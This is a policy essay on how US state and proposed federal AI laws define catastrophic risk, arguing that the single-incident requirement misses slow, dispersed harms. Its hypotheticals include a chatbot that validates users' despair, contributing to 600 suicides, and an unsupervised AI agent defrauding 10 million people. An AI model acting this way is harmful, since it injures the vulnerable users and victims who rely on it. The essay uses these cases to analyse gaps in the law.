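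The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, so a risk that counts in one state should count in the other, although the two laws differ in other ways.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
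| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly official advice on updating the law | Which models and developers it covers | Any part of the act |

The laws also differ in how their definitions are reviewed, and this difference could matter most for slow harms. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and covered developers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report starting in 2028. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office recommend changes to any part of the law, so it could propose dropping the single-incident requirement.

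### Sixty deaths and six hundred

If a model gave a terrorist group expert help in making a nerve agent, and the group killed 60 people with it at a railway station, the incident would meet all five conditions, unless the group could have found much the same instructions elsewhere.

Suppose a chatbot with 40 million users tends to agree with people in despair instead of steering them towards help, and this contributes to 600 suicides over two years. Ten times as many people have died, but in separate events with one victim each. The chatbot's behaviour is not on the list of conduct either. It has not helped anyone make a weapon or escaped anyone's control. To convict a person of murder for the same words, a prosecutor would have to prove an intent to kill or something close to it. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime, which is not on the list.

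The company could also argue that it did not foresee the deaths. At the current American suicide rate, about 11,000 people in a group of 40 million would die by suicide over two years anyway. Another 600 would raise that number by about 5 per cent, and the company would be unlikely to notice the increase unless it was looking for one.

In a third case, an unsupervised AI agent runs a scam for two years and takes $200 from each of 10 million people, for a total of $2 billion.

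| Condition | Nerve agent: 60 deaths | Chatbot: 600 deaths | Scam: $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| Material contribution | Yes | Arguable for each death | Yes |
| Large enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single incident | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| Listed conduct | Yes, a weapon | No | Yes, theft |

Some sudden disasters also fall outside the definition. If hospitals relied on a model that recommended the wrong dose of a drug one night, and 60 patients died, the deaths might well count as one incident, but medical error is not among the kinds of conduct the definition lists.

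### Could a court add the deaths together?

Neither state defines "incident". A lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of one faulty version of the chatbot, and that all 600 deaths arose from it. Insurance lawyers have argued over a similar question for decades, because many policies set limits for each "occurrence". Many American courts count causes instead of injuries, so a contaminated batch of food can be one occurrence however many people it makes ill.

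The wording of the AI laws makes this argument harder to make. The incident must involve the model "doing" one of the listed things, which points to the model's conduct rather than the company's decision to release it. California's form for reporting critical safety incidents must also include the incident's date, which fits an explosion better than a two-year pattern.

Adding up the deaths would not make the chatbot's behaviour a catastrophic risk, because it would still fail the fifth condition. But the scam's classification depends on whether a court would see one agent running one campaign as a single incident or as 10 million separate thefts. OpenAI's severity threshold has no single-incident requirement.

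### Why lawmakers kept the list short

After vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, a system for reporting harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, calls SB 53 an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

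In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent. As with the EU's Code, the official list therefore resembles the lists that companies had written for themselves. The legislature did not explain in the findings why the harm must come from a single incident.

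For a hearing in May 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote a background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), which divided the subject into frontier models and simpler software that predicts how people or things will behave. They called the simpler software's risks "concrete" and "common". One example was a tool that Toronto used to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The tool's errors left the beaches open on 64 per cent of the days when the water was unsafe. The staff called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but potentially catastrophic.

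That is a sensible way to choose each bill's focus, but it makes it easy to overlook the common harms that a frontier model can also cause. A chatbot that millions of people use for comfort does not fit well into either half of the paper.

Hochul objected that the original New York act was too vague. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an article from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes a memo in which she wrote that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Critics thought the problem was industry pressure. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that California had made significant changes to SB 53 "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers", and that Hochul then proposed almost the same text for New York. Legislators won back some stronger terms. Even if Route Fifty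 is right about the lobbying, that does not show that any company asked for the words "single incident".

There is a good argument for requiring a single incident. If one user in 10 million suffers a serious injury each year, a product with a billion users will be linked to 100 serious injuries a year, twice the number in the definition. Without some limit on adding up injuries, almost any very popular product could be said to cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers could have set a different limit, though, such as counting all injuries that share a cause within 12 months and requiring a higher total.

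Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and they have started to copy its definition. The Illinois bill that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 repeats the single-incident wording. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. But the auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, so a company that had never considered a slow harm could still pass.

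### Colorado's broader duty, and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, set no minimum number of victims and did not require the harm to come from one event. As enacted, it required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The act covered only this kind of harm but did not list its possible causes, so biased training data, a badly chosen measure of success and a change in who was applying could all count.

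The duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". If a developer sold software for sorting job applications and a customer used it to choose tenants, the developer would not have been responsible under this clause, even if it could easily have foreseen that use.

The act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes heavy criticism from industry, a delay from February to June 2026, and a challenge in federal court. xAI brought the challenge, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators then passed a replacement, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced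 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as a shift towards transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), if software materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or housing, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider.

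These rights are useful against an individual mistake but much less useful against a pattern. Suppose software rejects 70 per cent of applicants over 40 and 60 per cent of younger ones. Each rejected applicant can ask for a review, and each reviewer may find the rejection defensible. The gap shows up only when someone compares the totals, as New York City's auditors do for sex and race. The old law made the companies that had the totals responsible for comparing them.

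Developers must still tell customers about a system's "known limitations". But a developer that never tests for bias has no known bias to disclose, whereas under the old law it could have been at fault for missing a foreseeable one. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the companies, but victims have to work out that they have a case. Because of the repeal, nobody will find out how well the broader duty would have worked.

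### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses nearly the same definition as the states. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, "in a single incident". Its list of conduct is slightly longer than the states' because it includes help with cyber weapons.

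The bill would give the government more power to act on a catastrophic risk than the state laws do. BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, reports that licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers, and that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for these risks.

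The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts benefits more broadly than harms when testing whether a company has done enough. It requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits can be small and widespread, such as an hour saved each week for millions of office workers, but similarly small and widespread harms would not count because they do not come from a single incident. A model that comforted millions of lonely people but made some of them lonelier could therefore be credited for the comfort without the loneliness counting against it.

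Senators were working on a different plan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care normally covers any foreseeable injury, even to one person, so it could reach harms that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, unless the senators restricted it to catastrophes.

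Companies are also trying to influence the wording. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented lawmakers with its own draft bill on AI safety and security.

In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits do not depend on a list of harms written in advance, so they might remedy slow harm. But each of the 600 families in the chatbot example would have to show that the chatbot contributed to their relative's death.

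### Do chatbot laws fill the gap?

States have used separate laws to address some of the harms these definitions leave out. When SB 53 passed, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that states were also considering bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Newsom signed one of these, SB 243, two weeks after signing SB 53. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

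California's SB 243 requires chatbot companies to publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are talking to software.

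These laws would help with the 600 deaths because they require precautions regardless of whether a death was part of a larger incident. They would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, since BillTrack50 reports that the bill preserves states' authority to protect consumers and minors.

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A sudden rise could alert officials to a problem that no single family could see. But the figure doesn't cover what happened to users after the referral, and it depends on users mentioning suicide. An adult who gradually stopped seeing friends in favour of a chatbot, but never mentioned suicide, would not add to the total.
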